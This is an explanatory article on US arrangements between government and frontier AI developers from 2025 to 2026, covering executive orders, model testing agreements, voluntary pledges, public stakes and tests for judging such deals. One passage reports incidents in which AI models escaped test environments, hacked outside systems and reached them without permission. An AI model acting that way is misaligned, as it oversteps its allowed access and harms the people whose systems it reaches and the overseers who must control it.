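# How governments and frontier AI developers can structure their relationship: arrangements, powers and accountability

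## What each side holds, and how US policy moved from 2025 to 2026

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies train them. Governments ask these companies for pledges, test their models under negotiated agreements, review models before release, attach conditions to public money and land, buy AI services and run joint research. Some governments take shares in companies, and some writers propose that the state should run frontier development itself.

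The United States is the main case because most of the leading companies are American and US policy has changed quickly. It has no general federal statute on the release of frontier models, so the government relies on presidential orders, official requests and signed deals. To judge one of those deals, a reader has to know who the parties are and what each could have withheld.

### The parties

The developers are the companies that train frontier models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. Nvidia, the chipmaker, often takes part in the same discussions. Its chief executive and the leaders of five developers signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

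These companies want different things from Washington. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described their positions as of August. OpenAI wanted one federal standard in place of differing state laws. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and supported a government power to block high-risk releases. Google proposed an independent body, with industry backing and federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

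On the government side, six bodies matter most:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, and it serves as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
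- The Commerce Department, besides housing CAISI, runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It can therefore restrict which foreigners receive an American technology.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register carries as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".
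- The War Department, whose name in statute is still the Department of Defense, buys AI for the military. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).
- The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government.
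- The Office of Science and Technology Policy is the White House science office. Its head, Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology and has a hand in most AI orders.

For most of 2026, nobody had overall charge of federal AI policy. In early August, according to 高, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was leading the work jointly with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the White House had given no single official or department full responsibility. Senior figures also disagree about the aim. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, are among those who have encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer, are among those who worry that rules will slow the companies down.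 A developer may therefore hear different things from different officials. California, New York and other states have also passed their own AI safety laws.

### What each side has that the other lacks

A developer's main asset is the model itself. Before release, government evaluators can normally examine a model only if the developer provides it, and which version they receive matters as much as getting access. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

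Developers also employ the people who built the system and know what went into it. An agency can hire its own specialists, but it still has to ask the company how a particular model was made. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of Congress, says officials reviewing a model may ask about details such as its architecture, its training data, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The briefing also notes that Executive Order 14409 left unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as building benchmarks.

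Intelligence agencies collect classified information that no company could gather alone about which adversaries are attacking which systems, and how. They can therefore better judge whether a model's hacking skill would make a real difference to an attacker. The test that decides whether a model is a covered frontier model is also classified, so a developer can take part without knowing exactly which models the test covers.

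The other public assets are more familiar. Federal, state and local authorities control much of the access to the land, electricity and environmental permits that data centres need. The government is also a very large customer, and it has powers that no company has, such as prosecution and export control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to share two of its models with foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by cutting off almost all of its customers' access to them, Cybersecurity Dive reported, so in practice the order also closed the models to domestic users.

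The two sides negotiate because each needs something the other controls. The government can use export controls to stop a model from spreading, but officials need the developer's help to find out whether the model is dangerous. A developer can decline a voluntary test, but it depends on the same government for permits and contracts. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quoted by 高, calls the result a system of "soft compliance", in which the programme is voluntary in name but a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. This is one analyst's judgement, formed after a few tense months, but it fits OpenAI's conduct in June 2026, when the company limited a release at officials' request, without a binding order.

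### What an executive order can do without Congress

Most US policy in this field comes from executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to the executive branch. They need no vote, so a president can change policy quickly, and agencies must follow them as far as the law allows. They reach companies mainly through powers that Congress has already granted, and without such powers they have little binding force on a private company. For example, President Biden's AI order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to report their safety-test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence.

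The standard clauses at the end of Executive Order 14409 set out its main limits. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the president cannot use it to override a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided. The spending limit has practical effects for the software vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump used the order to create under the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget. Under another clause, the order gives no one a legally enforceable right. If officials kept a model for longer than the 30 days that the order envisages for review, the developer could not sue based on the order alone.

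A president cannot change a statute by order. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the legal definition of AI did not change because it is in a statute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, which alone can enact one. A president also cannot repeal a state law by order. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, and courts can strike them down.

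An order is also easy to undo, since any later president can revoke it. The instruments in the table differ mostly in whom they bind and how hard they are to reverse.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | Everyone within its scope, including the government | Congress amends or repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
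| Regulation | An agency issues it under a power that a statute grants, usually after publishing a draft for comment | Everyone the rule covers | The agency goes through the procedure again, or a court sets the rule aside |
| Executive order | The president signs it | Federal agencies | The same president or a later one revokes it |
| Contract | An agency and a company agree on an exchange, usually money for goods or services | The parties that signed | It expires, or a party ends it on the agreed terms |
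| Grant | An agency gives money for a public purpose and the recipient accepts conditions | The recipient, for as long as the conditions run | The project finishes, or the agency withholds money after a breach |

Contracts and grants appeal to an administration that does not want to regulate, because officials can write duties into them that no statute imposes on the industry at large. A company takes on those duties by signing, but they do not bind a developer that wants neither the grants nor the government's business.

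### From deregulation to case-by-case intervention

Trump repealed Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to identify measures taken under the Biden order that obstructed the new policy, so that agencies could suspend or rescind them.

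In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, his department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", but the body continued to test models.

America's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the government's AI website, lists three pillars, which are faster innovation, new AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), counts nearly a hundred federal actions in the plan. The plan mainly aimed to remove regulation and help companies build, but it was never purely deregulatory. When CAISI renegotiated its testing agreements in 2026, NIST named the plan as one source of the centre's instructions.

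Trump next moved against state AI laws, signing the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December 2025. He could not repeal those laws himself, so he directed the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome and sought to use federal funding to pressure states. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for national legislation.

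US policy changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack into computer systems. Officials who had spent 2025 arguing that regulation would give China an advantage now had to consider an American product that might help attackers break into American networks. Cybersecurity Dive called the policy change a "dramatic about-face". On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

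Government review of unreleased models became central to US policy again in June 2026. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary review of the most cyber-capable models, and within weeks officials had restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of Trump's allies objected. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes Sacks warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Investors and executives who spoke to Axios complained less about oversight itself than about case-by-case decisions made without published rules.

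The Congressional Research Service saw considerable continuity in the June order, which still relies on voluntary evaluation and partnerships with industry and disclaims any mandatory licensing. It also noted a shift in focus from the safety of AI systems, including their alignment with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. That is a fair reading of the order, but the text leaves out most of what companies experienced that month. Although the written policy stayed voluntary, the government became much more forceful with individual developers.

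By early August the administration had completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House shared the details with the companies that attended a meeting on 4 August but did not publish them. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask what standards officials were applying. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November midterm elections was essentially gone.

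The administration turned to a pledge instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it as the new AI czar. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Michael from the War Department, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. They report to Trump and Wiles. The group has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027. Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete, and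 that one possible outcome was to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department is continuing its model reviews, which have already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

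## Choosing an arrangement: aims, leverage and six tests

A government may want to know what a developer's models can do, prevent harm, secure AI for its own use, protect models from theft, share in the profits, or keep competition open. No single arrangement serves all six aims, and a deal that helps with one can set back another. Officials therefore need to decide on their aim before they choose an arrangement.

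### Six aims, and where they conflict

To find out what a model can do, officials need access to it and people who can test it. A testing agreement can provide both. To prevent harm, a government also needs the power to delay or restrict the model, or a developer that will agree to wait.

An agency that wants AI for its own work can buy it. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump signed three days after Executive Order 14409, requires the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies must also help companies secure data centres and advanced AI against theft, which could involve sharing information, joint testing and technical support. A government that wants a share of the profits can tax the companies or hold their shares. A government that wants to keep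 competition open can enforce competition law and offer every developer the same terms.

Some of these aims conflict. Testers learn more when they collect detailed information about models, but the Congressional Research Service warns that storing those details in federal systems could attract attackers. Limiting a dangerous model to a few users can hurt competition. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) mentions reported efforts by the White House and industry to give only a small number of organisations access to models that can find serious software flaws on their own. Those organisations get time to repair their systems, but also a tool that their competitors lack.

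Review also takes time, which matters to an administration that wants to stay ahead of China. Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The version he signed allows 30 days for review, less than some in the industry had expected.

### Why these deals go wrong

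Five ideas, most of them from economics, help to predict where an arrangement will fail.

Information asymmetry means that one party knows something important that the other cannot observe. A developer knows, for example, which unreleased models its own staff are using. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never leave. A company can use such a system to speed up its own research without its rivals knowing. A government that examines models only shortly before release would miss the system too. Asymmetry also hurts careful developers, because officials who cannot see inside any company have trouble telling careful companies from careless ones.

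Hold-up can occur after one side makes an investment that would lose much of its value outside the relationship. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre because officials have promised it a grid connection. The site will earn $12 billion with the connection, but without it the developer could sell the buildings and chips for only $4 billion. Once the money is spent, officials could demand new conditions costing up to $8 billion, and the developer would still do better to accept than to sell. But conditions costing more than $2 billion would make the whole project a loss. A developer that foresees this will want firm terms before it builds. Governments face the same danger when they are customers. If an agency rebuilds its classified systems around one company's model, the company can demand more money or tighter limits on use when the contract comes up for renewal.

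A commitment is credible if the party that made it would lose by breaking it, or if someone else can enforce it. The White House's published text of Executive Order 14409 includes a clause stating that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. This gives developers limited reassurance, because a president can revoke the order and the clause does not remove the government's other powers, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic that same month.

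Companies also make promises that nobody can easily enforce. The one-page September accord calls for companies to have four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord formalises self-regulation and refers only vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

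Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions shift towards the interests of the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, officials who rely on a company to explain its model may come to see the risks as the company does, and those who hope to work in the industry have a reason to avoid conflict with it. The June order creates another opening for influence, because developers can help officials select the trusted partners that receive a covered frontier model early. A developer could favour its largest customers, and officials might struggle to tell whether it chose them for commercial or security reasons.

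Finally, a government's roles as buyer, owner and regulator can conflict. The director of the NSA designates covered frontier models, and the NSA is part of the War Department, which buys frontier AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order gives this task to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. A military buyer wants a model quickly and on good terms, and an intelligence agency may want to use the model's hacking abilities itself. Either interest could affect a judgement about public safety.

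Owning shares would also give the government a financial interest in the company it regulates. Basu wrote that in September OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $70 billion. If regulators blocked a model and the company's value fell by a tenth, the public would lose $7 billion on its shares. In July, Abdullahi (2026) raised the possibility of such regulatory conflicts in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

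### The six tests

Anyone who designs or judges an arrangement can look for these problems by asking six questions.

1. What is its legal basis? It may rest on a statute, a contract, an executive order or nothing more than a public promise. The answer shows who can change the arrangement and whether a court would enforce it.

2. What does each side give and get? The duties need dates, because the side that performs first is the one exposed to hold-up. Under the June order, a developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release a covered frontier model to other trusted partners. In return it gets protection for confidential information and intellectual property, and a part in choosing those partners. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer cannot count on seeing the results.

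3. Who can read the terms? If only the parties can, nobody else can check whether one company got a better deal than another. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified threshold in the American system with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, called the American framework "secretive".

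4. What does refusal or exit cost? Legal penalties are only part of the cost, since a company may also put permits, contracts and political goodwill at risk. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A developer would be unwise to treat such requests as optional. The government's own exit costs matter too, particularly if it depends on one supplier.

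5. Who settles disputes? A developer might believe that its model falls below the threshold for a covered frontier model. Under the June order the NSA's director has the last word, and the developer cannot sue on the strength of the order. An independent arbitrator or a court would offer more protection to whichever side has less power.

6. Does the deal weaken the state's will to regulate? The way to find out is to ask what officials would lose if they acted against the company. They might lose dividends, an important supplier, access to the next model, or the political credit for a pledge they had praised.

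The table applies the tests to the main types of arrangement. The entries describe typical cases, and the wording of a particular deal can change any of them.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What each side gives and gets | Who can read the terms | Cost of refusal or exit | Who settles disputes | Risk to the will to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Usually none | Company promises conduct and gains goodwill | Usually everyone | Bad publicity, lost political favour | Usually nobody | Officials treat the pledge as a substitute for law |
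| Testing agreement | Signed document, not always enforceable | Model access in return for expert findings | Often only the parties | Lost cooperation, official suspicion | The parties, unless they name someone else | Testers fear losing access |
| Voluntary pre-release review | Executive order | Early access in return for security advice | Order public, details often secret | No direct penalty, but other powers remain | Officials | Private deals replace general rules |
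| Funding condition | Statute plus grant, lease or permit | Duties in return for money, land or permission | Often public in part | Lost support, sometimes repayment | Agency, then courts | Agency wants its project to succeed |
| Purchase contract | Procurement law and contract | Service in return for payment | Often public in part | Lost sales for the company, switching costs for the agency | Contract procedures and courts | Agency depends on its supplier |
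| Joint programme | Agency's research powers and an agreement | Both contribute staff, data or computing power | Varies, often restricted | Lost work and shared knowledge | The parties, under their agreement | Joint staff become reluctant critics |
| Equity stake | Company law and authority to hold shares | Shares in return for money or other benefits | Depends on disclosure rules | Losses on sale, possible political pressure | Courts | Strict rules can reduce the state's wealth |
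| Public control | Normally a statute | State gains decisions, owners may gain compensation | Statute public, operations often secret | Little chance to refuse | Courts and legislature | State oversees itself |
| Regulation by statute | Statute | Companies accept duties and gain common rules | Everyone | Penalties set by law | Courts | Lower, though companies can lobby over the rules |

### A broad bargain or an arm's-length relationship?

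Some writers want governments and developers to make a broad exchange across many of these areas. Buchanan and Collins (2025), who both worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, argue in *The AI Grand Bargain* (*Foreign Affairs*) that American AI can no longer advance on private money alone. They observe that companies could finance AI themselves because, unlike nuclear weapons or space flight, it quickly attracted paying customers. They think further progress depends on electricity, foreign talent and protection from foreign spies, and that companies need the government's help with all three.

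Their figures show how large the dependence is. Anthropic estimated that AI would require 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. A Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. The government can speed up permits, admit researchers and warn companies about hacking attempts. In exchange, companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and would expand their voluntary testing with CAISI. Working more closely with companies would also teach officials enough about the technology to decide better when to regulate it.

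Buchanan and Collins give good reasons for cooperation, but they do not say who would decide whether each side had kept its part. They concede that grand bargains often work better as slogans than as policy, and they expect constant renegotiation as the technology changes. The order in which the two sides deliver therefore matters. Officials have less left to withhold once they have issued a permit and a power line is running, while a company can reduce its cooperation at any time.

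The essay's historical model is the American railways of the 1800s. Private companies did most of the planning and building, while the government arranged permits and set safety requirements for air brakes, car couplings and the like. Railways had to follow these requirements, so the comparison supports binding standards at least as well as it supports voluntary testing. Buchanan discloses that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic would benefit from the bargain he proposes, though that does not refute his argument.

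Stix and colleagues suggest a narrower exchange, in which companies could tell the government about the advanced systems they use internally and get access to energy and better security in return. A small deal like this is easier to judge because each side can see whether the other has done what it promised.

The case for distance rests on the risks of capture and conflicting roles. If a government holds no shares in a company and does not depend on its products, it can block a release without harming its own interests. A state can keep its distance from a company and still impose strict legal duties on it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If he is right about their motives, a public stake would give the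 companies protection in exchange for some of their shares. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against both sides. Barnett and Scher consider light-touch policy extremely unsafe, and they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. Events in 2026 have borne out that expectation in the United States. They also reject a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI, because they see a high risk of war, authoritarian rule and loss of control over the systems. They want countries to build the means to halt dangerous development together. Their ranking of these options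 depends on a belief that the present course will probably end in catastrophe, which many people in government and industry do not share. Readers who reject that forecast can still ask whether a given arrangement would let anyone stop a dangerous project.

Whether a government should work closely with developers or regulate them from a distance depends largely on how it can obtain information. A distant regulator needs a legal right to demand information it cannot otherwise get, and Congress has not created a general one for frontier models. Until it does, federal officials have to offer developers something in return for much of their access. They can keep these deals separate so that a dispute over a military contract does not endanger safety testing or a power permit.

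### One aim, four arrangements

Suppose a government wants to know, before a new model is released, whether it could help attackers break into computer networks. The government could try to find out through a testing agreement, a purchase contract, a 5% non-voting stake in the developer or a statute.

A testing agreement entitles the government only to what it specifies. The early American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. With that access, evaluators can run their own hacking tests and look for abilities that the developer missed. But the right to test a model does not include the right to see the company's own test results or to be told about models it uses only internally. Negotiators have to write those disclosures into the agreement. The agreement also does not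 bind developers that have not signed it.

A purchase contract entitles an agency to the product it ordered and to the documents and tests the contract lists. This information may come too late, because agencies often buy products that are already on the market. A large customer can ask for clauses that give it early access or require the developer to report dangerous test results. Such clauses would in effect add a testing agreement to the purchase contract, and they could lapse when the purchase ended.

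The 5% stake would reveal the least. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds a share of that size, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Shares give their owner a claim on the company's value and whatever access to accounts and corporate records the law and the share agreement provide, but not, by themselves, a right to test a model. If the shares carried no votes, the government could not use them to help elect the directors either. Investors do receive warnings about risk. In its leaked prospectus, Basu reported, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but that warning doesn't show how well a particular model can hack. The government could negotiate further rights to information alongside the shares, but it could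 also do so without taking a stake.

A statute could require the same information from every developer it covers, including those that would never sign an agreement. A House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A duty to report reveals only what the company has found, so a government that wants independent results also needs a right to test. The draft SAFE AI Act would provide that right by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. However, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI progress.

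For this aim, the government should therefore start with a testing agreement that also covers the company's own results and its internal models. It should also seek a statute to cover developers that refuse to sign. Its purchases can give it leverage in the negotiations, but it would need another reason to acquire the stake, such as a share of the profits.

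## Writing voluntary commitments that can be checked

In a voluntary commitment, or pledge, companies tell the government and the public what they will do. Officials often help draft the text and then publish it. The government pays nothing and needs no vote in Congress, so the two sides can agree on a pledge quickly. The companies gain goodwill and may hope to prevent stricter rules.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, observe that pledges have advantages: companies can try different ways of meeting a pledge and can follow the same one in countries with different legal systems. But a company can also sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Its signature may then reassure the public even though its conduct has not changed.

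### What can give a pledge force

Publicity works when customers, staff, investors or journalists find out that a company has broken its word and punish it, so a commitment must be specific enough for them to tell. A promise to act responsibly is too vague, because the company can defend almost anything it does as responsible. If the company promises to hire an auditor by a certain date, a journalist can ask on that date for the auditor's name.

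Some public promises expose a developer to legal action under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If a developer advertised that outside auditors had checked its models when nobody had, the FTC could bring a case, and so could state attorneys general under similar state laws. A claim that the company's controls are "robust" would be much harder to challenge, because the company could point to some controls and dispute what "robust" means. The first penalty is often mild. The FTC typically obtains an order against repeating the deception, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

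The FTC must also choose to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and in December 2026 he attended the meeting at which six companies set dates for carrying out their latest pledge. If one of them broke it, he would have to take action against that company over a deal his own task force had promoted.

The third source of force is the threat of legislation, which was fairly credible in July 2023. The Biden administration announced its AI commitments alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, according to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and Biden signed the order that October. The threat is weaker now. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that House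 Speaker Mike Johnson has said technical progress "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. State legislatures can still act, but companies have little reason to fear that breaking a pledge will lead to a federal law.

### What 16 companies could show for their 2023 promises

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises:

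- to red-team their models
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could copy to run it
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated content
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- to study risks to society
- to develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about the technology.

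In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A developer could therefore release a strong model that fell just short of its best rival without those promises applying. For the September signatories, officials changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. That closed one gap, but "overall more powerful" was still open to interpretation. If a new model wrote better code than its predecessor but gave worse medical answers, the company would decide whether the promises covered it.

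The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations have come into force, and nobody withdrew the commitments when Trump repealed Biden's order, so they formally remain in place.

To test whether the companies had kept the eight commitments, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators: whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. The researchers then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024 for evidence on each indicator, which gave 480 company-indicator pairs. A pair scored 1 if the company's own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and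 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators) and Apple came last with 13% (four indicators). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on frontier model safety, took the top six places. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and each scored at least 60%. Earlier signatories also tended to do better.

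This difference may not be due to the forum. Its members include the largest developers, which have more safety work to write about, and membership itself may have counted as evidence for the indicators on sharing information through a forum. Apple, at the other end of the range, had signed the commitments only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average score of 17%. Wang and colleagues used three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged a little over half of the possible points.

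The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. A company scored zero if it had done nothing, if it had protected its weights without disclosing it, or if the researchers missed the relevant document. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the eleven also do little model development, so the promise suited them badly.

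The high scores need the same caution. A company can earn a point for external red-teaming by publishing a credible account of it, but the point does not show how hard the testers tried or whether the company fixed what they found. The scores also cannot show what the pledge changed, since a company may have planned the same work anyway. Public evidence best shows whether a company has given outsiders a reason to believe it, and most had not done so on weight security.

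Wang and colleagues conclude that the drafters should have specified the goal of each commitment and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company's business and making them publicly verifiable, for instance by having each signatory publish a report after six months. The report could separate new work from work the company would have done anyway.

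### The September 2026 accord

In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached beyond the test environment.

OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, raised the most alarm and led to a class-action lawsuit in California. Basu noted that, on the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. All three developers had promised in 2023 to red-team their models for cyber risks. That promise concerned what testers should look for and did little to ensure that the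 tests themselves were safe.

The new pledge deals with that problem directly. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All six companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the new pledge.

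webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report, goes through the text layer by layer. Each company promises to do four things:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
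2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

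The fourth layer could matter a great deal, because it gives people another route to the directors if executives ignore their warnings, as OpenAI's reportedly did. But the accord came with no enforcement mechanism, Duball reported. Trump's phrase "morally binding" means in practice that a company that breaks the accord has behaved badly but has not broken a law or a contract. He also said it was "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, but courts cannot enforce the accord as they can a constitution.

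Trump defended self-policing on practical grounds, telling reporters that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. If he is right, the third layer will be hard to carry out, because it depends on outsiders getting into the models.

### Who audits, who pays and who sees the result

The signatories did not settle who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that they also left open what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a demanding team and give it full access, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules on who can do the work. Her objection still holds,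 and anyone can check it against the text.

Desai also argues that the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might use them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and the evidence for them. Neither group is necessarily qualified to assess a whole AI system. State audit laws and proposals for certified private overseers may eventually settle who qualifies, but the companies have to choose assessors before then.

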